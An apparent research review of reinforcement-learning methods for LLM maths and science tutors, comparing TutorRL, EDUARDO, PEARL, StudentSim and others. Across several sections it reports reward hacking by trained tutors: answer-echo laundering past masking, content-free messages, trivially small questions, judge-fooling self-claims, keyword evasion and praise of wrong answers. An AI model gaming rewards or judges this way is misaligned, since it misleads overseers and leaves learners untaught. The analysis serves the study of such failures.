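For the final test they switched the judge from Qwen to Gemma, which comes from a different family of models. A tutor that had learned to exploit a quirk of the Qwen judge would probably lose its advantage. But Gemma used the same leakage prompt, so both judges could miss a tutor that exploited a gap in the prompt's definition of leakage, for example by spreading steps over several messages. Macina and colleagues' much higher figure is consistent with such a gap, though they also used a different judge model.

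The helpfulness prompt's criteria are that messages are short, natural, complete and in English, and that the student does most of the talking. None of them covers whether the tutor's help was useful. A tutor that keeps asking "What do you think comes next?" could meet all of these criteria, and only the student's low solve rate would count against it.

The team also tested its tutors on MathTutorBench, an independent benchmark in which tutors write the next reply in a conversation and a pedagogical reward model compares it with a human teacher's. On the scaffolding task, the untrained model beat the teacher 37% of the time, the λ = 0.75 tutor 48% and the λ = 1.25 tutor 57%. This suggests that the tutors improved by more than the training judge's standards. Yet the λ = 0 tutor, which gave away nine in ten solutions, scored 39%, slightly above the untrained model. Testing only single replies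 would not have revealed this tutor's flaw, although the same reward model rated its replies poorly in full conversations.

None of these precautions addresses the simulated student. Its parameters are frozen, so it can't learn in the ordinary sense, and the tutor can change only the text it sees when it tries the problem again. The student is also unusually cooperative, because it is told in its instructions that it will face a test and had better work with the teacher, who knows more mathematics.

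Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, tested how closely a model given such instructions resembles real pupils. They adapted the student prompt from TutorRL, gave it to GPT-4.1, and compared the model's replies with what middle-school pupils had written at the same points in online mathematics chats. Only half the time did the simulated pupil make the same kind of contribution as the real one, such as answering or asking for information. It was right too often, and it reproduced only about 2% of the real pupils' mistakes. Models fine-tuned on real chats resembled pupils more closely in most respects, but still reproduced fewer than one mistake in ten.

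TutorRL's student is a weaker model working on harder problems, and its errors are real failures to solve them, so these figures don't apply directly to it. But they suggest that practice with a chatbot may not prepare a tutor for a child who adds two fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they trained with only one student model, covered only mathematics and tested no real learners. They also note that measuring learning properly would take a delayed test of whether the student can transfer the method to new problems.

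### Rewarding the next answer

A few months before TutorRL, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, tried rewarding one reply at a time. They took conversations from MathDial, a dataset in which paid workers tutor a simulated student played by GPT-3.5. At each point they collected four possible replies: the human tutor's, one from GPT-4o and one each from two smaller Llama models. They scored each reply as

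score = w × (predicted chance that the student answers correctly next) + (1 − w) × (rubric score).

The prediction came from a language model trained to judge, from the conversation so far, whether the student would answer the tutor's latest question correctly. GPT-4o gave the rubric score, based on whether the reply was accurate, moved the student forward, identified the mistake, gave a useful hint, withheld the final answer and encouraged the student. With w set to 0.5, the researchers formed 9,662 pairs of replies whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to make the higher-scoring reply in each pair more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely.

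The predicted chance that the student's next answer would be correct was 65% with the trained tutor, compared with 49% with GPT-4o and 45% with the human tutors. The trained tutor scored 9.37 out of 10 on the rubric, almost the same as GPT-4o's 9.40, while the human tutors scored 6.97. Increasing w, the weight on correctness, generally raised predicted correctness and lowered the rubric score, but going from 0.75 to 1 did not raise predicted correctness further.

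These results show that training improved the scores it targeted. The predictor and GPT-4o rubric used to choose the training pairs also measured the outcome, whereas TutorRL at least used a different judge for evaluation. Given one question that the student went on to answer correctly and one that the student got wrong, the predictor ranked the first higher only about 76% of the time. It was also trained on data from a simulated student, and its accuracy on human tutors' questions may not hold for questions optimized to score well on it.

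In this design, the tutor sets the question on which its reward depends, so it can raise the reward by asking an easier one. In one of the test problems, a trader buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen, and the student has confused the trader's income with her profit. GPT-4o's reply worked out the profit on half a dozen, $5, and told the student to recalculate the total. The predictor gave the student a 59% chance of getting that right. The trained tutor asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?", and the predicted chance rose to 84%. GPT-4o gave both replies 10 for teaching quality, so the trained tutor's reply had a higher combined score (0.92 against 0.80) only because it asked a smaller question.

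Asking for a smaller step is often good teaching, and here it also avoided GPT-4o's mistake of doing half the solution for the student. Scarlatos and colleagues report that their tutor raised its predictions mainly by setting concrete, manageable tasks, most of which needed more than simple arithmetic. But the score doesn't account for how difficult the question is. The student who divides 50 by 2 hasn't had to work out that the cost of half a dozen matters, which is the part of the problem they had got wrong.

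Human ratings did little to settle whether the questions were better. Two university students compared replies at 50 points in the conversations, and on average they preferred the trained tutor to both GPT-4o and the human tutors. But their rankings of which reply would most likely lead to a correct answer correlated at only 0.06, barely above chance, and their rubric scores correlated at only 0.15. Scarlatos and colleagues name the absence of real students as the main limitation of the work.

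Rewarding a tutor for the student's next answer encourages questions that are too small. TutorRL's reward is less vulnerable to this because the final test is always the original problem. Asking for 50 ÷ 2 brings the tutor no reward unless the conversation eventually helps the student find the whole profit. But this reward encourages the tutor to leave the whole method in the transcript. The tutor can still ask a series of easy questions that together contain the solution, so that the student only has to put the pieces together.

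The training method matters as well as the reward. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also trained a tutor on about 36,000 pairs of complete conversations, generated in advance and ranked by reward. This tutor raised the solve rate by 16.4 points but leaked the answer in 35.6% of conversations, more often than the untrained model did. They argue that a tutor does better when it trains on conversations it produces during training, because a fixed collection can't contain the habits it develops along the way.

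### Later attempts to close the gap

*UCO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reward for right answers doesn't distinguish a student who understands from one who echoes the tutor. Its method scores every turn instead. Part of the score measures how likely the student model is to give a correct response after the tutor's message. That probability also rises if the message contains the response, so this part alone doesn't rule out echoing.

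The rest of the score discourages too much help. Another model writes hints at five levels, from an open question to a complete worked example of a similar problem. The program finds the level at which the student is most likely to respond correctly and rewards the tutor for giving one level less help than that. Wei and colleagues compared their tutor with others using TutorRL's 500 problems, student and judge, so their main comparison still measures whether the student succeeds with the conversation in view.

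In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a checker to block any tutor message that reveals the final answer. The student never receives the message and asks for a different kind of help. Stating the answer therefore does not increase the tutor's reward, and the developer does not have to balance a penalty against that reward. Xu and colleagues also trained the tutor with four kinds of simulated student. One had no preference about teaching style, and each of the other three accepted only messages in its preferred style, such as a comparison of alternatives or a plan broken into steps.

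Averaged over seven kinds of student, the solve rate was 36% without help, 48.6% with an untrained tutor, 52.7% with a tutor trained by TutorRL's method and 69% with one trained by the paper's own method. But the student is still tested on the original problem and can see the accepted messages during the test. The checker allows intermediate calculations and partial solutions so that it doesn't block legitimate guidance. A message that converts 1/3 and 1/4 to twelfths and asks for 4/12 + 3/12 doesn't state 7/12, so it passes the rule about final answers.

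## Training a tutor on an unaided test with a new problem

Macina and colleagues, two of whom had worked on TutorRL, kept its simulated student but changed the test to stop tutors from scoring well by leaving the solution in the transcript. After the conversation, the student attempts a new problem of the same kind and can read only what it wrote itself. In October 2026 the researchers released the tutors they had trained this way as EDUARDO, in four sizes from 4 to 27 billion parameters. Tutors that gave solutions away did about as well on the new test as tutors that didn't, and the researchers had to add a separate penalty because training on the test alone did not stop tutors from giving solutions away.

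### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

The new problems are near-transfer versions of problems from BigMath, which TutorRL also used. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each one with different numbers or a different story but the same method of solution. For example, "What is the sum of the prime factors of 85,085?" became the same question about 34,034. The answers are 53 and 50, so a student that only remembers the first answer will get the new problem wrong. Gemini then solved each new problem without seeing its earlier answer, and the researchers kept the problem only if the two answers matched. They also rejected versions that the student model found much easier or harder than the original. This left 8,671 pairs. Working alone, the student model solved about 29% of the originals and 28% of the new versions.

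Before the test, the program replaces every tutor message with the word "(hidden)", a step called masking. Suppose the tutor has been helping with 1/3 + 1/4 and the test problem is 2/5 + 1/4. If the student wrote "both fractions need the same bottom number", it can still read that sentence during the test. If the tutor wrote the sentence and the student replied "OK", only the "OK" is left.

### How the reward works

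The student attempts the new problem 16 times without tutoring and 16 times after the conversation. If p_before and p_after are the shares it gets right, and p_after is higher, then

gain = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before).

The denominator is the student's room for improvement. A student that goes from 4 right answers out of 16 to 10 has a gain of (0.625 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.5, because it closed half the distance to a perfect score. Going from 12 to 14 also gives 0.5, so the tutor can get the same gain on easy problems as on hard ones. If the student gets worse, the gain is p_after − p_before, a negative number.

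When the gain is positive, long messages reduce the reward. The tutor has a budget of 150 tokens (mostly words or parts of words) for each message and 512 for the private reasoning before it. If every message is 300 tokens long, the reward in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Longer messages count more in this calculation, so the tutor can't make up for a long message by adding several short ones.

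A conversation must also pass two reward gates. An LLM judge reads the transcript together with the problem and its correct answer, and votes three times on each gate. The handover gate rejects a tutor that:

- states the final answer before the student has;
- names the key method before the student has attempted anything;
- lays out the solution so fully that only arithmetic is left.

A step phrased as a question still counts as telling the student what to do. For example, a tutor that asks "What do you get when you factor out x?" is telling the student to factor out x. The tutor may name a method after the student has made an attempt, or demonstrate it on a different example.

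A tutor fails the correctness gate if it says something false, approves a wrong step or leaves a mistake uncorrected. It also fails if it asks the student to repeat its words or never engages with the problem. Macina and colleagues saw tutors game the reward in these last two ways during development. In some conversations, the tutor gave the answer and had the student repeat it, so that the answer appeared in the part of the transcript that masking leaves visible. The researchers call this "answer-echo laundering". In other conversations, the tutor sent messages with no content and got credit for progress that the student made alone. The researchers looked for such behaviour by reading conversations and having a separate judge score how much of the work the student had done.

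A conversation that fails either gate earns −0.2, whatever the student's gain. The researchers used the same −0.2 for all four sizes because on their test, unlike TutorRL's, telling the student the solution brought no advantage that the penalty had to outweigh. Oddly, a tutor that passes both gates can earn less than one that hands over the solution. If it leaves the student so confused that the student falls from 8 right answers to 4, the reward is −0.25.

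### Why the tutor kept telling

To see what each part of the method contributed, Macina and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter tutor four times, once with the full method and three times with one part missing. They tested every version on the same 494 problems, with masking and new test problems for all. The last two columns show how often a pedagogical reward model scored the tutor's next reply higher than a human teacher's, in conversations with simulated students from MathDial and real pupils from Eedi.

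| Training | Gain | Solution handed over | Beats teacher, MathDial | Beats teacher, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | +0.25 | 31% | 78% | 72% |
| Without the gates | +0.23 | 61% | 65% | 74% |
| Without masking | +0.24 | 13% | 65% | 59% |
| Tested on the original problem | +0.23 | 47% | 56% | 65% |

Without the gates, the tutor gave the student the solution about twice as often, but the student's gain was almost the same. The 95% confidence intervals for the two gains, 0.21 to 0.29 and 0.20 to 0.27, mostly overlap.

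As in TutorRL, each update strengthens the conversations that scored best on a problem, here out of 16. If conversations in which the tutor tells score as well on average as those in which it teaches, the updates won't tend to make telling rarer. The better test kept telling from raising the gain but didn't penalize it. The gates add a penalty, and even a small one should push the tutor away from telling, since no increase in the gain offsets it.

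The evidence doesn't establish how often this tutor gave solutions away before training. The recorded rate is 17%, but 70% of the untrained model's messages reached the student blank because the model used up its allowance on private reasoning, and a blank message can't give anything away. Training without the gates may therefore have preserved or strengthened an existing tendency to give solutions away.

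Telling probably did no worse on the test because the student can copy what the tutor says. When the tutor explains a method and the student restates it, the restatement survives masking, so the student can use it on the new problem. Macina and colleagues report that the student's gain levels off at about 0.24 whether the student works out the answer or copies it. They also found similar gains with other tutors that gave away the solution at very different rates. An untrained model with 14 billion parameters gave the solution in 98% of conversations and produced a gain of 0.19, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it in 5% and produced a gain of 0.21.

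Some of the gain may not come from the tutor. With the untrained 4-billion-parameter model as tutor, the gain was still 0.10, even though 70% of the model's messages were blank. The student may do better on the second problem because it can look back at its own work on a similar one. The researchers conclude that the simulated gain is a poor way to rank tutors and base their claims about teaching quality on outside benchmarks.

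Testing on the original problem raised handovers from 31% to 47%, even with both gates in place. This may be because an answer the student has repeated earns reward again when the test asks for that same answer, so the reward encourages what the gate is meant to prevent. This version also did worst against human teachers on MathDial, which suggests that training with a new problem on the test helped the tutor in conversations unlike those it trained on.

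The effect of masking is harder to judge. The version trained without it has the lowest handover rate in the table, but 27% of its messages were blank and 40% of its conversations ran out of space before they finished. Both problems hide handovers and probably lowered its other scores too. On MathDial, it also averaged 1,597 tokens of reasoning before each reply, compared with 456 for the full method. Macina and colleagues suggest that masking discourages the tutor from solving the problem privately, since only the student's writing earns reward, but they acknowledge that the overlong reasoning makes the comparison harder to interpret.

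Each row of the table comes from a single training run of one model size. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for chance differences between runs, which seem to have been sizeable in TutorRL's experiments. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a 30-point difference from removing the gates, but it could explain the smaller differences between benchmark scores. On Eedi, the tutor without gates scored slightly higher than the full version.

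The gates also did not reduce handovers at every model size. The 27-billion-parameter tutor handed over solutions in 9% of conversations both before and after training, while the 14-billion-parameter tutor's rate fell from 98% to 32%. The two smaller tutors still handed over solutions in 25% and 31% of conversations, several times the rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What training added and removed

Macina and colleagues also examined how training changed the largest tutor's style. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro label the tutor's messages in 100 simulated conversations, using a scheme of 13 tutoring moves from TutorMoments, a benchmark that Zhang, Ross and colleagues introduced in *When Help is Unhelpful*. Explaining fell from 18.5% of moves to 3.9%, and supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, and requests for the student to justify an answer rose from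 9.0% to 21.8%.

The gates explain the fall in telling, but they don't require the tutor to ask for justifications. It could have used analogies or hints instead. Asking why makes the student write down reasoning, which masking leaves visible during the test, so the researchers describe the increase in these questions as something the tutor discovered. The tutor did have some encouragement from its training instructions, which included a direction to let the student choose the method and a statement that students remember best what they put into their own words.

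Setting the student independent work fell to 0.0% of the tutor's moves. A teacher who says "try the next one alone" withdraws help, as scaffolding requires, and the benefit appears over several problems as the student comes to need the teacher less. EDUARDO's conversations cover one problem and then end with a test, so the benefit of handing work over to the student never comes in time to affect the reward. The student may solve more problems in later sessions if the tutor keeps asking questions, but nothing in this training would show whether the student could manage without those questions.

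In one printed example, the trained tutor avoids telling but still leaves the student little to think about. The student must find the third term of a sequence that starts 2, 6 and triples at each step. The tutor breaks this one-step problem into three questions. It asks what the second term is, then what rule the problem gives for getting from one term to the next, and then what to do to 6. The student reads the first two answers off the page and multiplies 6 by 3. The untrained tutor does more of the work by stating that tripling 2 gives 6 before it asks for the next term, which Macina and colleagues count as telling.

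### TutorRL under a stricter test

The researchers also ran the released TutorRL-7B through their own test. It looked far worse there than the tutors trained with a penalty had looked in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' results.

| | TutorRL's own test | EDUARDO's test |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage, untrained model | 29% | 93% |
| Leakage, TutorRL | 5–25%, depending on the penalty | 83% |
| Judge | Gemma3-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
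| Hint that names the method before an attempt | Allowed if the tutor involves the student | Counts as leakage |
| Maximum length | 16 turns | 21 turns |

The untrained model is the same in both tests, so its jump from 29% to 93% must come from how the researchers measured leakage. "Try a common denominator" would fail EDUARDO's rule as an opening hint for 1/3 + 1/4, but TutorRL's judge could accept it. EDUARDO's rule would probably also reject the calculator conversation, where the tutor supplies 9² and leaves the student only the arithmetic. Longer conversations also give a tutor more chances to leak, and a stronger judge may detect more leaks. Neither paper scores the same transcripts under both sets of rules, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

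TutorRL still leaked 10 percentage points less than its untrained starting model, a gap larger than the sampling error. Its training therefore reduced telling under the stricter definition, but by much less than in the earlier figures.

On a new problem, with the tutor's words hidden, the student gained no more from TutorRL's tutoring (0.13) than from the untrained model's (0.14). On the original problem, the gains were 0.22 and 0.18, a difference small enough to be chance. In TutorRL's own test, even the most heavily penalised tutor raised the solve rate by about twice as many points as the untrained model did. Much of that advantage may have depended on the student being able to see the tutor's words.

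### Students that learn too easily

All these results depend on a frozen student like TutorRL's, whose only memory of the lesson is the text it is given. Masking the tutor's words makes sense for such a student, which could otherwise copy them during the test. But children remember some of what a teacher says without writing it down, and can forget things they wrote themselves an hour ago. Real pupils also write very little, averaging about four words a turn in the online mathematics chats that Scarlatos and colleagues studied. A transcript with the tutor's side hidden would therefore contain almost nothing, however much the pupil had understood.

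Most developers who simulate students tell a capable model to act like a learner. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that fluent conversation makes such simulations look more valid than they are. A developer should specify what the simulated learner knows and doesn't know, and how teaching should change that knowledge. Without such limits, a model told to play a confused student still has the knowledge to solve the problem, and its training to be helpful and correct can override the role.

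*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, uses the term "fake confusion" for cases where a simulated student expresses a misunderstanding without a real gap in knowledge, or gives it up unrealistically quickly. Suppose such a student writes that 1/3 + 1/4 is 2/7 and corrects itself as soon as the tutor asks, "Are you sure?" Training would reward the tutor for that question, which might not help a child who believes that you add fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators. If the developer then tests the tutor with the same kind of simulated student, the question will wrongly appear to work there too.

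EDUARDO avoids part of this problem because its student, like TutorRL's, makes real errors and isn't told to act confused. Macina and colleagues say they chose this design because models prompted to play students act out their errors and learn "unnaturally well". But a language model's failures on competition-style algebra may not resemble a child's misconceptions about fractions. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and they add that a tutor trained with one student may adapt to that student's weaknesses.

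The outside tests give mixed evidence on whether the skills transfer. On MathDial, training raised the largest tutor's win rate over human teachers from 82% to 89%. On Eedi, where the tutor responds to real pupils, its win rate fell from 84% to 82%. The 9-billion-parameter tutor improved on both tests, from 38% to 82% on MathDial and from 57% to 78% on Eedi. A reward model produced these scores by rating single replies, so they cannot show whether any pupil would have learned more.

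Giving the simulator more information about a student helps only a little. Scarlatos and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a summary of how the real student had behaved in the conversation it was to imitate, but the model still reproduced the student's mistakes less than a fifth of the time. Even the models the team trained on real chats responded in much the same way whether the student they were playing was chatty, terse or ready to give up. The researchers also warn that rewarding a simulator for high realism scores can itself lead to reward hacking, as the simulator learns to exploit errors in the scoring.

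### Training the student first

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research and the University of Illinois tried to build a better simulated student from records of real learners before training a tutor with it. Their system learns first from many students' records and then from one student's, so that each simulator imitates a particular person. They built 60 simulators: 30 of chess players, 15 of people learning English and 15 of mathematics students.

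Each simulator received two scores. Behavioural fidelity measures how closely the simulator's responses match the real student's. In chess, for example, it is the share of positions in which the simulator chooses the move the player made. Guidance responsiveness measures how often the simulator corrects a wrong response after reading a tutor's advice.

In chess, StudentSim predicted the player's move 51% of the time, compared with 45% for Maia2, a model designed to predict human moves, and 23% for GPT-5.4, which was given a description of the player. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is somewhat uneven because StudentSim, unlike GPT-5.4, received a list of likely moves from Maia2. In mathematics, StudentSim was only slightly better than GPT-5.4 at picking the student's actual answer from four options (64% against 61%).

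StudentSim also corrected itself after advice more often than GPT-5.4, in 91% of chess positions compared with 72%. This does not make it a more realistic student, because its training records for guided responses always end with the correct answer, which teaches it that advice leads to success. Real players often misunderstand or ignore advice. Yang and colleagues leave open how closely the simulator's response to advice matches what the same person would have done. Answering that would require a study of real students receiving the same guidance.

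The simulator also responds better to direct correction than to questions. In chess, it found the right move 99.6% of the time when the tutor explained the error and the correction, but 76.5% of the time when the tutor used Socratic guidance, asking leading questions without naming the move. A tutor rewarded only for the simulator's next move would therefore earn the most reward by giving direct corrections.

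Yang and colleagues started with this kind of reward when they trained a tutor. The tutor receives a position in which a real player made a poor move and writes advice. The simulator reads the advice and chooses a new move, and the chess engine Stockfish measures how much better that move is. An improvement worth five pawns gives a reward of about 0.76. If failure gave no reward, direct correction would average 0.76 and Socratic guidance 0.58.

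The researchers then multiplied the reward by two more scores. One falls when the advice misdescribes the board, for instance by mentioning a piece that isn't there. The other falls when the advice departs from a chosen teaching style, in this case Socratic, according to the formula

style score = exp(−2(1 − p)),

where p is the estimated probability that the advice is Socratic. If p is 0.05 for direct correction and 0.95 for questions, the average rewards become about 0.11 and 0.53. The style score reverses the tutor's incentive, much as the gates do in EDUARDO. It may also be open to format gaming. The part of the system that estimates p learned from a simpler classifier based on word frequencies, so a tutor might score well by using the vocabulary of Socratic teaching while still giving the move away.

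Eight competitive chess players then compared three tutors without knowing which was which. One had no reinforcement learning, one was trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student, and one was trained with StudentSim and the two extra scores. The players gave 74 sets of ratings across 30 positions.

| Tutor | Advice without a misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to a student who prefers questions (1–5) |
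|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor came first on all three measures, and also when the researchers counted only the three strongest players. But two of the measures closely match extra scores in its reward, one that penalised false descriptions of the board and one that favoured Socratic advice. The reward for the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 included neither score. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to their simulator, arguing that the extra scores depend on its internal workings, which a closed model such as GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. To separate the effect of the simulator's moves from that of the extra scores, they would need to train another tutor with StudentSim's moves alone. The fairest available comparison is the general rating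 for guidance, on which the StudentSim tutor led the GPT-5.4 tutor by 0.23 points on a five-point scale.

The GPT-5.4 tutor's advice was free of misleading errors slightly less often than that of the tutor with no reinforcement learning, by three ratings out of 74. In ratings by the three strongest players, the gap was wider, at 57% against 70%. This may be because the reward did not check facts. It depended only on the simulated player's next move, so advice that pointed to the right move for a false reason could earn full marks. The players who rated the advice were judging its quality, not learning from it, and Yang and colleagues leave testing whether real students would improve to a later study.

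## Training a tutor on rubric scores and engagement

When a tutor's training reward is the student's score on a later test, patience, encouragement and good questions raise the reward only if they raise the score. Some developers reward these qualities directly by having an LLM judge score each dialogue against a rubric. The reward then depends on what the judge detects in the transcript, whether or not the student learns.

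*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Bias includes the length effect discussed earlier, as well as higher scores for flattery and self-praise. Noise tends to cancel out over thousands of dialogues, but bias consistently shifts scores in one direction, so training can amplify its effect. For example, *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained a general model to follow instructions. Early in training, the model began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, which misled the judge. *AdvancedIF* reports that adding two criteria that had the judge check for such tricks solved the problem.

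Rubrics that list things a reply should contain are easy to satisfy by writing more. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90% of the rubric's weight went to such criteria, such as stating a particular medical fact. After training, a judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's replies on 86% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78%. The trained model had learned to write longer replies with more claims. The long lecture on 1/3 + 1/4 would satisfy a tutoring rubric in the same way.

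### PEARL's eight dimensions

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a mathematics tutor on a rubric with eight dimensions. The table lists each dimension and a shortcut that rewarding it could encourage.

| Dimension | What the judge looks for | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct explanations and feedback | Say little that could be wrong |
| Leakage control | No answer or decisive step before the student has had a chance to reason | Collect a token attempt, then tell |
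| Completeness | All steps covered, right answer reached, proper conclusion | Walk the student through the solution |
| Cognitive load | Short, clear, relevant messages | Ask trivially small questions |
| Socratic guidance | Good questions, with the student doing the solving | Ask more questions than the student needs |
| Metacognition | The student explains and checks their thinking, and the method is summed up | Add "How do you know?" to every turn |
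| Adaptivity | A change of strategy or difficulty when the student needs it | Announce a new approach and repeat the old one |
| Emotional support | Encouragement, with mistakes treated as chances to learn | Praise everything, including 2/7 |

Each dimension partly limits how much a tutor can gain by exploiting the others. A tutor that praises 2/7 as correct loses points for accuracy, and one that never helps loses points for completeness. But this works only if no dimension can outweigh the rest, so how the scores are combined into a reward matters as much as which dimensions are scored.

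For each problem, the tutor holds eight dialogues with the same simulated student. The program then works out the reward as follows:

1. The judge scores several criteria within each dimension. It sees the correct solution and the simulator's record of what the student has mastered.
2. A reward gate sets every score to zero if the dialogue is incomplete. Without it, a tutor could ask two elegant questions, stop, and collect high marks for leakage control and emotional support.
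3. The program averages the criteria within each dimension and rounds the result to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, so that the tutor doesn't chase tiny fluctuations in the judge's scores.
4. A turn-count penalty lowers the scores of dialogues that are longer than the shortest completed one in the group.
5. Within each dimension, the program compares a dialogue's score with the group average and divides by the spread of the group's scores. It then averages the eight results. This prevents a dimension with widely varying scores from dominating.

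PEARL's gate penalizes a tutor that withholds help until the dialogue runs out, which creates the opposite incentive to EDUARDO's handover gate. Only one of PEARL's eight dimensions covers leakage.

The turn-count penalty is gentler than it sounds:

penalised score = floor + (score − floor) × 0.98^(extra turns).

The floor is the bottom of the score's band, which is 0.8 for a score of 0.9. A dialogue that scores 0.9 but runs eight turns longer than the shortest gets 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.98⁸, or about 0.885. It still ranks above any shorter dialogue in a lower band, but the loss of 0.015 can have a large effect because step 5 divides by the spread. If all eight dialogues score 0.9 and half of them run eight turns longer than the rest, the short ones get +1 and the long ones −1, the same values they would get if the two groups differed greatly in quality.

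The researchers added these parts one at a time. Reinforcement learning without the rounding, the turn-count penalty or the separate comparison of dimensions raised the average score from 81.5 to 88.6, but the dialogues grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. Metacognition rose from 58 to 91. Despite the higher average, leakage control, the criterion that most directly protects the student's own reasoning, fell from 76 to 74. Comparing the dimensions separately raised it to 85. The turn-count penalty, added last, cut the dialogues from 15.0 rounds to 6.9. Guidance fell by about 5 points, but the average rose slightly, to 92.9.

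More than half of the rounds had therefore added nothing to the judge's overall score, though they may have earned credit for guidance. This is consistent with a tutor asking more questions than the student needs. Chang and colleagues present the growth as inefficiency rather than reward hacking, and they don't report the other shortcuts in the table.

All of these scores come from the judge used in training, which rated PEARL above GPT-5.1, by 92.9 to 91.8. An outside judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated PEARL lower than GPT-5.1, by 84.2 to 85.7. Teachers who compared whole dialogues without knowing which tutor was which also preferred GPT-5.1, in 52% of comparisons against 38%. Both judges and the teachers favored PEARL over the untrained model. The training judge scored it 13 points higher and Gemini 15 points higher, and teachers preferred it by 64% to 31%. The gain in Socratic guidance was smaller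 with the outside judge, at 4.2 points from Gemini compared with 9.5 from the training judge.

Gemini is only a partly independent check, because it used the same eight dimensions and an earlier Gemini model had written the example scores the training judge learned from. The teachers' preferences are better evidence, though they concern dialogues with simulated students. On 300 pairs of dialogues, the training judge agreed with teachers 82% of the time overall but only 69% when the two dialogues were close in quality. Late in training, a tutor's eight attempts at a problem are likely to be close in quality. The reward model from MathTutorBench, which was built to rate single replies, agreed with the teachers 51% of the time, which is about chance.

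### Rewarding questions and penalising keywords

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, used simpler signals to train a science tutor for Chinese primary-school children. Their full reward for a reply was

0.4 × cognitive lift + 0.4 × engagement − 0.2 × directness.

- Cognitive lift compares the tutor's reply with the child's question on Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale that runs from remembering to creating. An LLM judge assigns the levels, and the score is the difference divided by 5.
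- Engagement measures surface cues that, in the platform's records, tended to accompany follow-up questions from children. They include rhetorical questions, analogies, extreme language and openings that invite a guess.
- Directness is the share of a topic's listed keywords that the tutor introduces. Words that the child has just used don't count.

Suppose a child asks why plants need sunlight, a level 2 question, and the keywords are "photosynthesis", "chlorophyll", "glucose" and "carbon dioxide". A tutor that replies "Plants use light to make glucose, which we call photosynthesis" stays at level 2, uses no cues and introduces two of the four keywords, so it earns −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1. Another tutor replies, "What if you were the biggest tree in the world? Can you invent an experiment to find out what sunlight does for you?" If the judge rates that at level 6 and the cues earn full marks, the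 reward is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.72. But the tutor could ask almost the same thing about rain or soil, and the child may not know how to begin.

The tutor can avoid the keyword penalty just as easily. "Leaves use light to turn air and water into food" tells the student the whole idea without using a listed word. Rewarding the engagement cues also risks causal Goodhart, because vivid wording alone may not make a child curious if exciting topics led to both the vivid replies and the additional questions.

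Wang and colleagues report a conflict between parts of the reward, but they don't report seeing these possible shortcuts. They tested each tutor on 30 questions with a simulated child, and counted a success when the child stated the target concept and the tutor never used a keyword. The tutor succeeded on 50% of questions after supervised fine-tuning, 63% after reinforcement learning without the directness penalty, and 43% after reinforcement learning with it. Keyword leakage was also higher with the penalty (23%) than without it (13%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty suppressed scientific vocabulary too broadly and worked against the engagement reward.

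That explanation is tentative, because the gap between 63% and 43% is six questions. In a separate search over reward weights, every trial with a directness weight of at least 0.2 and an engagement weight of at most 0.4 scored below zero on the team's combined measure of success and leakage. The full reward used weights of exactly 0.2 and 0.4 and scored 0.317 in the main comparison, so the results seem to vary a lot between runs or settings. The success measure also uses the same kind of keyword list as the penalty, so a tutor that explains the idea in other words can pass both.

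### Praise in place of correction

In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) report what they call reward hacking in a small side experiment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on scores from a larger Qwen model. The larger model scored each conversation, giving one point for each of five qualities: managing cognitive load, inspiring active learning, deepening metacognition, stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner.

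The tutor began opening almost every turn with a stock phrase such as "That's great to hear! You mentioned that you're...". In one printed conversation, a student says that Pythagoras's theorem gives the perimeter of any triangle from two sides. The tutor calls this a great insight, repeats it, and asks whether the theorem applies to right triangles. Repeating a student's words may look like adapting to the learner, and none of the five points depends on accuracy. But the finding comes from an informal reading of transcripts, and Tio and colleagues don't trace the phrase to any one criterion.

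They also warn of "agreeable inaccuracies", where a tutor affirms a student's false statement. Their counts don't show that training made these more common. GPT-4.1 found 40 in about 148,000 words from the trained tutor, or 0.27 per thousand words, and only one in the original model's 679 words, or 1.47 per thousand. One error is too few for a comparison. Counting errors per thousand words also favors a wordy tutor, because padding lowers the rate without removing any errors.

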